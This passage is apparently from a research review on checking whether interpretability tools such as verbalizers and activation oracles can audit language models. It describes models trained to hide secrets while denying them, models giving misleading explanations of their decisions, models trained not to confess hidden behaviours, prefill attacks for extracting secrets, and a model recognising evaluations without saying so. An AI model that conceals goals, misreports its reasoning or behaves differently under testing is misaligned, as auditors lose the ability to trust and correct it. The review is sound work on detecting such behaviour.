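Agents with a verbalizer could do this without seeing any of Haiku's training data. Typically, an agent would ask for a recipe, get one with chocolate in it, run the verbalizer on the activations from the response and find descriptions that mentioned "known reward model biases". Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not one for the idea that connected the biases. The verbalizer added nothing when agents could search only the early training data, because a search for "reward model" found the invented paper almost immediately.

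This is good evidence that a verbalizer can help an auditor find something real, but it is an incomplete test of the method. Every run examined the same misaligned model, and the agent knew there was misalignment to explain, so we can't calculate a false-alarm rate from the success rate. The verbalizer also began as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its weights already contained the invented paper. It might have mentioned reward models without reading them from the activation, and ruling that out takes a different kind of test.

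The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work on this kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. Verbalizers trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the network mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor working with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

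### Models that keep secrets

Estimating a miss rate takes more than one planted objective. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of models that use a secret but deny knowing it.

A Taboo model gives hints about one word, such as "gold", without using it. The word doesn't appear in its training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. A User Gender model answers questions as if the user were, for example, female, while claiming not to know the user's gender. A Secret Side Constraint model receives an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text, and follows the instruction without revealing it.

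The researchers confirmed that each model had learned its secret. For example, when they asked a Taboo model to choose any word and give hints about it, it consistently chose its secret word. On tests of this kind, the secret-keeping models did about as well as ordinary models that had been told the secret, while models without the secret scored at or near chance.

A small language model then acted as the auditor. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one extraction method, and had to guess the secret. The methods that read activations included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to an earlier layer to show which words the network would predict from there. Other methods used only text. In a prefill attack, for example, researchers write the start of the secret-keeping model's reply ("My secret is:") and let the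 model continue.

When users made ordinary requests, both the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The researchers also extracted the same kind of information from the unaltered models, which generally didn't help. This shows that the improvement came from the planted secret, not from extra text in the auditor's prompt. The exception was the Base64 family, because the unaltered model could already decode some Base64.

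When users asked for the secret directly, prefill attacks were the most successful. They and a variant that has the model write the user's next message exposed the secret more than 90 per cent of the time for the Base64 and gender models. Almost every method failed on the Taboo models. Activation oracles, which are verbalizers that answer questions about activations, later did better than the earlier interpretability methods (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *Activation Oracles*). They were right 21 per cent of the time on the Taboo models and 59 per cent on the Base64 models, compared with 4 and 52 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method on each.

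The readouts that failed on Taboo may still be faithful. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse to reveal its word without representing the word in its activations, so the secret is present for only some of the refusals. If it is absent, a readout that doesn't mention it is correct about that activation. The auditor has still missed the secret, but a better verbalizer wouldn't have helped, whereas reading the activations during a different task might.

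Other tests with secret words show that results depend heavily on which token positions researchers examine. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) took verbalizers trained on four ordinary models and applied them, unchanged, to twelve versions of those models that concealed a word. The descriptions stated the word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. Bazzani and Mossing found that the word appeared far more often in descriptions from the start of the model's reply than from anywhere else.

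Auditors can get a cleaner signal if they also have the model from before the secret was planted. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the Taboo model and translated the difference into text. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tried.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a problem when an auditor reads many descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing gave the open model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because necessary information was missing. They kept the cases where the model invented the information without admitting it, and looked for descriptions suggesting that the information was made up. In transcripts without fabrication, about 1 per cent of descriptions raised a false alarm. If errors were independent, an auditor who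 read 100 descriptions of such a transcript would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, since $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. The auditor therefore needs to know how often a whole transcript produces at least one false alarm.

### How confident to be in a single answer

Some readouts deserve more trust than others, but an error rate doesn't distinguish between them. A method is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways of assigning a confidence level to an activation oracle's answer.

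They used four oracles, for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, and 20 secret words. Each word had its own Taboo-style model. With 100 prompts to the secret-keeper and three ways of questioning the oracle, this gave 6,000 samples per oracle for each method. The five measures were:

- **Answer probability:** the probability that the oracle assigns to the word it wrote.
- **Agreement:** the share of 20 sampled answers that give the most common word.
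- **Stated number:** the oracle's reply when asked how confident it is, from 0 to 100.
- **Label scoring:** the probability that the oracle assigns to the label "very high" when asked to choose among five labels.
- **Forced choice:** the probability of the best candidate when the oracle has to choose among the 20 words.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error,

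$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\right|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ answers, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of those that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. A method could get a low error by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence, so they also report AUROC, here the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

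| Confidence measure | Answers correct | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement, default sampling | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Stated number | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Label scoring | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

The ranges cover the four oracles. The confidence scores that the oracles stated were useless for all four. The Gemma-2-9B oracle gave its confidence as "100" almost every time and was right 22 per cent of the time, which accounts for its calibration error of 0.78.

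Forced choice works best if the auditor can list the possible answers. The oracles often wrote "secret" or "password" in free text, and a list rules out those answers. When the answer must be free text, agreement among sampled answers is the most dependable measure. Torrielli and colleagues found that five words with known answers were enough to tune the randomness of the sampling. With more known answers, a rescaled answer probability is about as good and requires one generated answer instead of 20.

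An auditor looking for an unknown objective has neither a list of candidates nor known answers. The auditor can still use agreement and answer probability to rank readouts by credibility, but can't treat the scores as probabilities. Forced choice also always picks one of the candidates, so it would return a word even for a model with no secret. Every model in the study had a secret, so the study doesn't show how confident the oracles would be about a model without one.

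Filtering by confidence also reduces false answers but misses more correct ones. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, sampled ten answers for each secret-word question and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 per cent to 94.3 per cent among the answers kept, but only 19.4 per cent of the questions still had an answer. The share of all questions answered correctly therefore fell from about 47 per cent to about 18 per cent. The filter suits an auditor who has time to follow up only a few leads, but it would be dangerous for one who assumes that a missing answer means there is nothing to find.

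### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a method makes no errors in $n$ independent tests. If its true error rate is $p$, the chance of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of $p$ that brings this chance down to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a method makes no errors in $n$ independent tests, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate is about $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is very nearly 3. After 60 error-free tests, the bound is therefore about 5 per cent. Lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300 error-free tests, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000. One error in 60 tests raises the bound to about 8 per cent.

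Misses and false alarms need separate tests. If 30 of the 60 models contain a secret, a method that classifies every model correctly could still have a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of up to about 10 per cent each.

The tests also have to be independent, and asking one model about one secret in 60 different ways is closer to one test than to 60. In the calibration study, accuracy varied about tenfold from one secret word to another. The study's 6,000 samples are plenty for comparing confidence measures on its 20 words, but the precision of an estimate for a new word depends mostly on how many words were tested.

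*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. If a method found the behaviour in all 56, the formula would give an upper bound of about 5 per cent on its miss rate. But models with the same behaviour might be similarly easy or hard for the method. If it always gave the same result on models that share a behaviour, there would be only 14 independent tests, and the exact bound would be about 19 per cent.

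The bound applies only to cases like the ones tested. Sheshadri and colleagues found that audits succeeded more often on models taught a behaviour through synthetic documents than on models trained on demonstrations of it. Audits were harder still when the models had been better trained not to confess. A perfect score on 60 models trained with documents would therefore be little evidence of how well the method works on models trained on demonstrations, and the formula doesn't account for this difference.

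### Whether planted facts resemble learned ones

Auditors mostly want to find things that nobody planted, and the main worry about testing with planted facts is that they are unusually easy to read. Cywiński and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier draft, when they trained the Taboo and User Gender models without any unrelated conversations. The activations became biased towards the secrets, which made methods that read activations unrealistically effective on the Taboo models. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret.

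Planting with documents may have a similar effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a study of how deeply models believe implanted facts, reports that documents work best when they are consistent with one another and state the fact directly, while realism matters much less. Models usually learn facts from scattered passages that are often vague or contradictory. A fact that thousands of documents state consistently may be more prominent in the activations than one the model pieced together from such passages. Cywiński and colleagues likewise expect that secrets that arise more naturally could be spread more widely through the network and harder to extract.

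There are also reasons to expect planted facts to be harder to read out than naturally learned ones. Researchers train these models not to reveal their secrets, but most of what a model knows has had no such training. A verbalizer trained on an ordinary model's activations is also being used on a model whose weights have since changed, whereas naturally learned facts were already present when the verbalizer was trained.

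The Taboo models are also less artificial than they look, because they infer a word that their training data never states. The hidden-objective version of Haiku went through several stages of training, as commercial models do. I don't expect either point to settle whether these models are too artificial, since researchers chose what the models would learn and roughly how they would learn it.

Some known answers don't have to be planted in the model. Bazzani and Mossing took 996 extracts from books written between 1700 and 1920, along with blog posts by writers whose ages were known and English essays by writers whose first languages were known. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the period, age group or first language, using either the text or a verbalizer's descriptions of Qwen's activations. Qwen did better with the descriptions under almost all of the 32 wordings of the question. Its ordinary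 training had apparently taught it to detect these traits but not to report them.

The known answer in this test, though, is a fact about the writer, not about Qwen. If the descriptions place a book in the wrong century, the verbalizer may have misread the activations, or Qwen may have misjudged the book. When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can separate these two explanations by checking whether the model acts on the secret.

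## Showing that the answer came from the model and not from the interpreter

A verbalizer can correctly name a planted secret without reading it from the activations. The verbalizer in the audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 began as a copy of the altered model, so it could have produced the secret from its own weights.

A correct answer can come from the interpreter instead of the model being studied. The language model that labels a sparse autoencoder's features may work out a sensible label from the texts alone, and a researcher who reads fifty descriptions may follow up the one that fits an existing suspicion. Independent evidence may then confirm the answer, but the method would still fail on a model whose secret the interpreter couldn't guess.

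An auditor needs privileged information, which is available from the model's internals but not from its input, its output or the interpreter's own knowledge. To test whether a method provides any, researchers can remove the activations, replace them with others, run the method on a network with random weights, or check how much they could have learned by asking the model.

### Taking the activations away

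The easiest control to run gives the interpreter the text that the target model read, but no activations. If the interpreter answers as well as it does with the activations, the test didn't require privileged information. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried this control on two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model that has had no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a language model to answer questions about activations, and gives it the activations for every token at one layer.

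The questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods. They asked about something named in the input, such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or a star's constellation. The target model and the interpreter were versions of the same model, either Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-8B. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of question:

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only, no activations |
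|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

With Llama, LIT was significantly better than the text-only control on the two types of question about athletes, and significantly worse at matching foods to countries. The marking may partly explain LIT's better results, because an answer had to appear in the first 20 tokens, which penalised the text-only model for its longer replies.

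LIT never sees the text, but activations contain enough information to rebuild it. Li and colleagues trained another model on 8.8 million passages to do this, then asked an ordinary copy of Llama to answer the questions from the reconstructed text. Its average accuracy was again 0.64. A verbalizer could be doing both steps itself, recovering the words and then answering from its own general knowledge.

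*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this problem text inversion. It tested publicly released activation oracles on three tasks where recovering nearby text can't help, and they performed at or near chance on all three. In one task, an oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target model had written any of the answer. A longer account of the same research, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports that the oracle suggested "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the answer was 138 or −8,369.

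The same researchers also ran an oracle with no activations at all. Their target, Qwen3-32B, has learned about events that are politically sensitive in China but often gives false answers about them or refuses to discuss them. The oracle seemed good at revealing what Qwen withheld, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the transcript did about as well, and on some topics the oracle revealed more without activations than with them. The oracle had started as a copy of Qwen, so it had already learned about these events, and its training as an oracle had apparently made it less censored.

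However, Karvonen and colleagues found that oracles could recover biographical facts trained into a target model even when the input text didn't contain them, which text inversion can't explain. Bauer and colleagues have since assembled tests designed to resist text inversion, but they still consider it the main reason oracles are hard to evaluate.

### Swapping the activations

A stricter control keeps the text and the question the same but changes the activations. If the readout comes from the activations, it should change too.

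In one such test, Qwen3-32B received problems in two versions, one complete and one missing necessary information, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared word for word in its reasoning on both versions. The model's state should still have differed because of the missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

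The oracles did better when the activations were altered directly. The researchers added a "pirate" direction to the target model's activations, but so little of it that a language model reading the target's text found nothing unusual. The oracle still detected a change.

Natural language autoencoders have passed a more demanding version of this control. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the twelve models that concealed a word included three copies of each base model, one hiding "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The researchers gave all three copies the same prompts, which contained none of these words. At positions where the text was identical, the descriptions named the copy's own word 12 to 25 per cent of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8 per cent of the time. The verbalizers had never been trained on the altered models, so neither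 the text nor the verbalizers' training can explain the difference.

A swap can also reveal words that a verbalizer tends to use anyway. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that "book" appeared in 40 per cent of their descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B models that were hiding some other word. An auditor who had tested only the model hiding "book" would have thought the verbalizer very successful.

Li and colleagues instead varied the facts that they trained target models on. They used biographies of invented people, with details such as home country and favourite food. In one set, the details fitted stereotypes suggested by the names. They shuffled those details among the people for a second set, and made up fantasy names and details for a third. For Llama, LIT named the right country 72 per cent of the time in the stereotyped set, 3 per cent in the shuffled set and never in the fantasy set. On the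 shuffled set, its answers matched the original details better than the ones the target had learned, so they were evidently based on the names.

They then reversed the experiment by training the verbalizer on the fantasy people and using an ordinary Llama as the target. The target had no information about these people, so a faithful verbalizer would have had nothing to report. LIT was right 27 per cent of the time, averaged over the six details. In a similar test where the target had also been trained on the people, LIT was right 24 per cent of the time. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each detail had at most ten possible values, but there is no sign that training the target on the people made any difference.

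I think these results are compatible with the success on "moon", "ship" and "snow". The verbalizers were different, and a model trained to hint constantly at one common word probably represents that word much more prominently than it would represent one of many facts about an obscure person. So a method can pass a swap test for one kind of secret and fail it for another.

Another way to try to avoid shared knowledge is to use an interpreter from a different family of models. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations from one layer, its average accuracy on the original six kinds of question was 0.08, compared with 0.61 when Llama read the same layer. Ministral could answer most of these questions when given the text, so it had failed to recover even the input from the activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) reports more success with a single verbalizer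 for several families. It conveyed the gist of an activation about as well as a model's own verbalizer but was worse at retrieving exact facts.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the thousands of places where a response could appear by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs a similar test, using a network with the same design as the target but with random weights. If a method finds the same thing in the random network, the finding is not evidence of anything the target learned.

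In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution maps still looked plausible after the researchers randomized the network's weights. Work in 2018 and 2019 showed that probes could recover a good deal of information from random representations. Researchers also began to use control tasks, in which a probe must learn arbitrary labels, such as a random category for each word. A probe that learns these easily may also be learning the real task by itself, rather than finding the answer in the network.

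More recent methods have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of those models. A language model labelled the features, and the researchers measured how well each label predicted which texts would activate its feature. The scores for trained and random networks were similar. A good score therefore shows that the label describes which texts activate the feature, but the feature may reflect only patterns in the text.

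*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) gives a similar example from chemistry. Linear probes on a network that designs molecules predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586, but they scored 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly taught it something, but the probes were measuring something else.

This happens because different words or atoms still produce different activations in a network with random weights, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Researchers can get a more precise answer by randomizing only one block of the network, or by using a checkpoint from partway through training. A finding that still holds after one of these changes doesn't depend on the training that the change removed.

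Some methods mostly pass a control in which the network has random weights. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for features in a network's individual dimensions, found none of 175 features in two models with random weights, although it found 11 in a third. But I would expect a verbalizer to pass this control rather easily, even if it normally relied on text inversion. Activations from a random network would look nothing like the ones it was trained on, so it might well write nonsense about them.

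### Plain questioning on the same budget

Even a method that reads the activations may be unnecessary if an auditor could learn the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder. When a model's answers are enough to reveal how it behaves, a tool that seems to uncover something inside the model may only be helping the auditor get more out of those answers. A fair comparison therefore gives every auditor the same questions and answers, but only some of them the tool's output.

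Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small model, Gemma-2-2B, to decide whether to buy a car, whether to choose a film or whether a request breaks a safety policy. Each case listed ten facts, and each copy followed a randomly generated decision tree that used one to four of them. For example, a copy might flag a request as a violation when oversight was low, logging was off and the risk score was above 70.

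A third of the copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, and a third learned only to give decisions. The rest learned to give misleading explanations based on facts the real rule didn't use. In the example, such a copy might cite the user's trust score and the complexity of the request.

Every auditor received a copy's decisions on the same ten random cases. GPT-5.1 used these, along with any extra information, to write a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that guess to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of its predictions that matched the copy's decisions, with 90 per cent intervals of roughly two points either way.

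| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The copy's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Ordinary gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

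Relevance patching is a form of gradient attribution that changes how the calculation runs backwards through the network. The two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 points when the explanations were absent or misleading. They also helped when the explanations were truthful, but asking the copy for its explanation helped more. The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing did not reliably help in any of the three conditions.

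Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten cases with the copy's decisions, $V$ its explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the copy's decision on it. Call the accuracy of the best possible predictor $A$ if it has only $D$, $V$ and $X$, and $A_W$ if it also has $W$. Then

$$A \le A_W \le A + \sqrt{\frac{I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)}{2}}.$$

The conditional mutual information $I(Y;W \mid D,V,X)$ measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows the ten examples, the explanation and the new case.

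The proof starts with the best predictor, which always chooses the more likely answer. Its accuracy is therefore one half plus the average distance between its probability of "yes" and one half. The tool's output can change that probability, but accuracy can't rise by more than the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality limits that average to the square root of half the mutual information.

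If a truthful explanation states the whole rule, then $V$ and $X$ already determine $Y$, so the mutual information is zero and no tool can improve on the best predictor. The limit is loose when the mutual information is above zero. A gain of 5 points requires at least $2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$ nats, which is less than 1 per cent of the 0.69 nats in an evenly balanced yes-or-no decision.

The limit also applies only to ideal predictors. GPT-5.1 isn't one, so a tool could help it by making information in the ten examples easier to use. Some evidence for this comes from a simple program that used no information from inside the model. The program was given the fact that the rule was a decision tree, and it took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. It scored 78.5 per cent on the copies with misleading explanations, almost the same as relevance patching.

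Relevance patching did add something, because it was better at identifying which facts the rule used. Without explanations, it scored 78 on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly included facts, compared with 68 for the program and 62 for GPT-5.1 with only the examples. Knowing the right facts doesn't always lead to the right decisions, because the auditor must also work out thresholds such as the risk score of 70.

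Zhong and colleagues also examined what the tools were measuring in the car-buying models. They scored each fact with each tool and calculated how much of the variation in the scores depended on whether the fact was in the rule. The figure was 56 per cent for relevance patching, 19 per cent for ordinary gradients and 2 per cent for the logit lens. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores depended on which fact was being scored. An auditor could use the logit lens to see that the model was processing the car's brand, but not whether the brand affected the decision.

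This is a small model with simple rules, and real auditors can choose their questions instead of receiving ten at random. With only three examples, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading, and the lead shrank as the number of examples grew, so an auditor who can ask thousands of questions might gain very little from relevance patching. But a real model's motives may be much harder to infer from its answers than a rule about four facts.

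Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern in AuditBench, their collection of models with hidden behaviours. On models trained on synthetic documents to have a behaviour and then trained not to confess it, tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, but tools that only organised the questioning raised it more. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise judges a tool by how much it improves on a predictor that doesn't use it.

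### Autoencoders that started from false descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start training a natural language autoencoder with summaries that Claude writes from the text alone. These summaries are therefore another possible outside source for what the verbalizer later writes. One experiment tested how much they matter by retraining autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B and changing only the summaries.

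In the mildest version, every summary ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to add this sentence to all its descriptions, but reconstruction training removed it within the first 100 of nearly 800 steps. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, for example by comparing things to its merchant networks. After 200 steps, only 0.6 per cent of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. This is reassuring and easy to explain, because the descriptions have a length limit and a remark that is the same for every activation takes up space that could hold information useful to the reconstructor.

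The researchers then asked Claude to make every statement in the summaries false. In its summary of a notice for a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude wrote that the craft originated in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After reconstruction training, the autoencoder that started from false summaries explained 0.68 of the variance in the activations, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. But 99.3 per cent of the first autoencoder's claims were implausible, meaning they didn't fit the text.

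The ordinary autoencoder wasn't very accurate either. Its share of plausible claims fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during reconstruction training, which agrees with the finding in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that this training adds unsupported details. For the autoencoder with the false start, the share rose only from 0.08 to 0.7 per cent.

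The reconstructor may have rebuilt the activations so well from almost entirely false descriptions because Claude still usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Even an autoencoder trained only on the last paragraph of ordinary summaries, which describes that word, reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied consistently with the text, so the reconstructor could learn to decode them.

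An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* helps explain why false details in a description add so little to the reconstruction error. Changing one claim to a false alternative moved the reconstruction almost at right angles to its existing error, and increased the error by only 0.06 degrees. Using the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

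The false-start experiment used one fairly small, older model and 20,000 documents, a fifth as many as the configuration it was based on. Claude judged the claims against the text, and that comparison can't settle whether they were faithful to Qwen. A larger autoencoder might correct more of a bad start. But a reconstruction score that barely distinguishes true starting summaries from false ones can't show that a verbalizer's claims came from the activations.

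### When an explanation matches known biology

Biologists often trust an attribution map because it highlights DNA they already know to be important. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field relies far too much on such examples. They had a language model extract information from 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, and checked 100 of them by hand. In 86 per cent of the papers, researchers used only one interpretability method. Nearly half the papers relied on visual inspection to check the results, most reported one to three successes, and only 2.81 per cent described laboratory experiments to test the results.

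Zhou and colleagues then trained three kinds of DNA model to predict where five proteins bind to the genome. They applied five attribution methods to each model and compared the maps with binding sites known from experiments. The methods often disagreed about the same prediction. The highest average rank correlation between any two methods was 0.37, where 1 would mean that they ranked every position in the same order.

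The maps overlapped well with the known binding sites of CTCF, a protein whose site is long and distinctive. For SP1 and TBP, whose sites lie in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, most maps missed the sites almost completely. Individual examples that looked convincing were still easy to find.

If five methods produce five different maps and a researcher publishes one because it highlights a known binding site, the map agrees with biology partly because of that choice. Zhou and colleagues point out that even without this kind of selection, a map can match the biology by coincidence while the network relies on something else.

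A mismatch with known biology is also ambiguous, because the map may still describe the network correctly. Suppose a network predicts SP1 binding from the abundance of the letters G and C, which are common around SP1 sites. A faithful map would highlight the surrounding DNA and miss the binding site, so it would fail the comparison with biology.

To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the input and measure how the network's prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues masked the positions that each method ranked highest and measured how quickly the prediction weakened. For CTCF, it weakened rapidly under some methods' rankings, but for SP1 and TBP, no method reliably found the positions that drove the predictions. The test is imperfect because a network may respond strangely to masked DNA, but the result doesn't depend on what a biologist expects to find.

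The fragment-length finding in Alzheimer's disease is more interesting as a readout because Goodfire's researchers expected the features to track methylation. People would probably have accepted a methylation result more readily, but it would have been easier to attribute to the interpreters.

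## Testing claims about what a model believes, which nobody can look up

Suppose a verbalizer describes an activation as "the model thinks it is being tested". A readout about a model's inner state is true exactly when it is faithful, so verifying the claim and validating the method use the same evidence.

Developers want to know whether a model believes it is being tested because they use tests to predict how it will behave after release, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The model's own writing is a poor guide to whether it has recognised one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked about an interaction afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5 per cent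 of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for its predecessor, Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted only 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5. Asking doesn't fully solve the problem, because the question may give the model the idea and a deceptive model may lie.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have a similar problem with constructs, their term for attributes such as anxiety and intelligence that nobody can observe directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed judging a measure of a construct by whether its scores behave as a theory of the construct predicts.

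In one of their examples, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A researcher can use the test to predict sweating without interpreting it, but one who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety has to consider that it might measure academic ambition instead. If it measures anxiety, friends should rate high scorers as tense, and patients with anxiety should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should also be related to students' career aims. In the example, the friends' ratings and the patients' scores fit the anxiety theory, and career aims have almost no relation to the scores, so ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

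Cronbach and Meehl also recommend comparing groups that ought to differ, but they warn that scores can match the groups too closely. A scale of attitudes to the church should give churchgoers higher scores on average, but not in every case, because some people attend without enthusiasm. Similarly, a model would sometimes be wrong about whether it was being tested. If a measure of that belief flagged every test and no ordinary conversation, it would probably be detecting where the transcripts came from.

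Changing the attribute and checking whether the score changes too gives stronger evidence. Even then, a successful prediction doesn't prove that the measure is good or that the theory is right. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated". A failed prediction could mean that the measure is bad or that the theory is wrong.

### Evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

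Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the same reasoning to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises tests without saying so. From each transcript, they took the activations at 50 random tokens of Claude's responses and had the verbalizer describe them. A language model graded each description for signs that Claude thought it was being evaluated, and one description with such signs was enough to flag the transcript. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. A separate grader checked Claude's written responses for the same signs.

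If the measure works, it should flag more transcripts from evaluations than from real use. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, a programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 per cent as a rough noise floor. The measure flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. However, two out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so an evaluation with a rate of 6 per cent isn't clearly above the floor.

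The researchers then tried to change Claude's suspicion directly. They computed a direction from the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt that said it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Adding such a direction to a model's activations is called steering. Steering towards the test prompt raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it, including on evaluations where Claude never voiced suspicion.

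They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered answers became a message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within the noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that natural language autoencoders can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. They recommend using this measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, because they don't claim that it is calibrated. If it flags 20 per cent of transcripts, that doesn't mean Claude suspects a test 20 per cent of the time.

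The absolute number also depends on how many descriptions the researchers read per transcript. If each description independently had a 1 per cent chance of showing awareness, reading 50 would flag about 39 per cent of transcripts, and reading 200 would flag about 87 per cent without any change in Claude.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

Claude might recognise the format of an exam without believing that anyone is testing it, much as a student recognises exam questions when practising at home. Some of the descriptions counted as awareness mentioned a benchmark's format or name. The realistic rewrites also removed much of the exam format, so the measure should fall whether it tracks recognition of the format or belief that a test is under way.

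Linear probes have confused evaluation with exam format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained probes on activations from the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with ordinary chats, so tests always look like exams. Devbunova added conversational test prompts and ordinary requests rewritten as exam questions. The table shows the percentage of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

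| Prompts | Probe with usual training | Probe with all four kinds in training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test prompts | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary chats | 0.0 | 0.0 |
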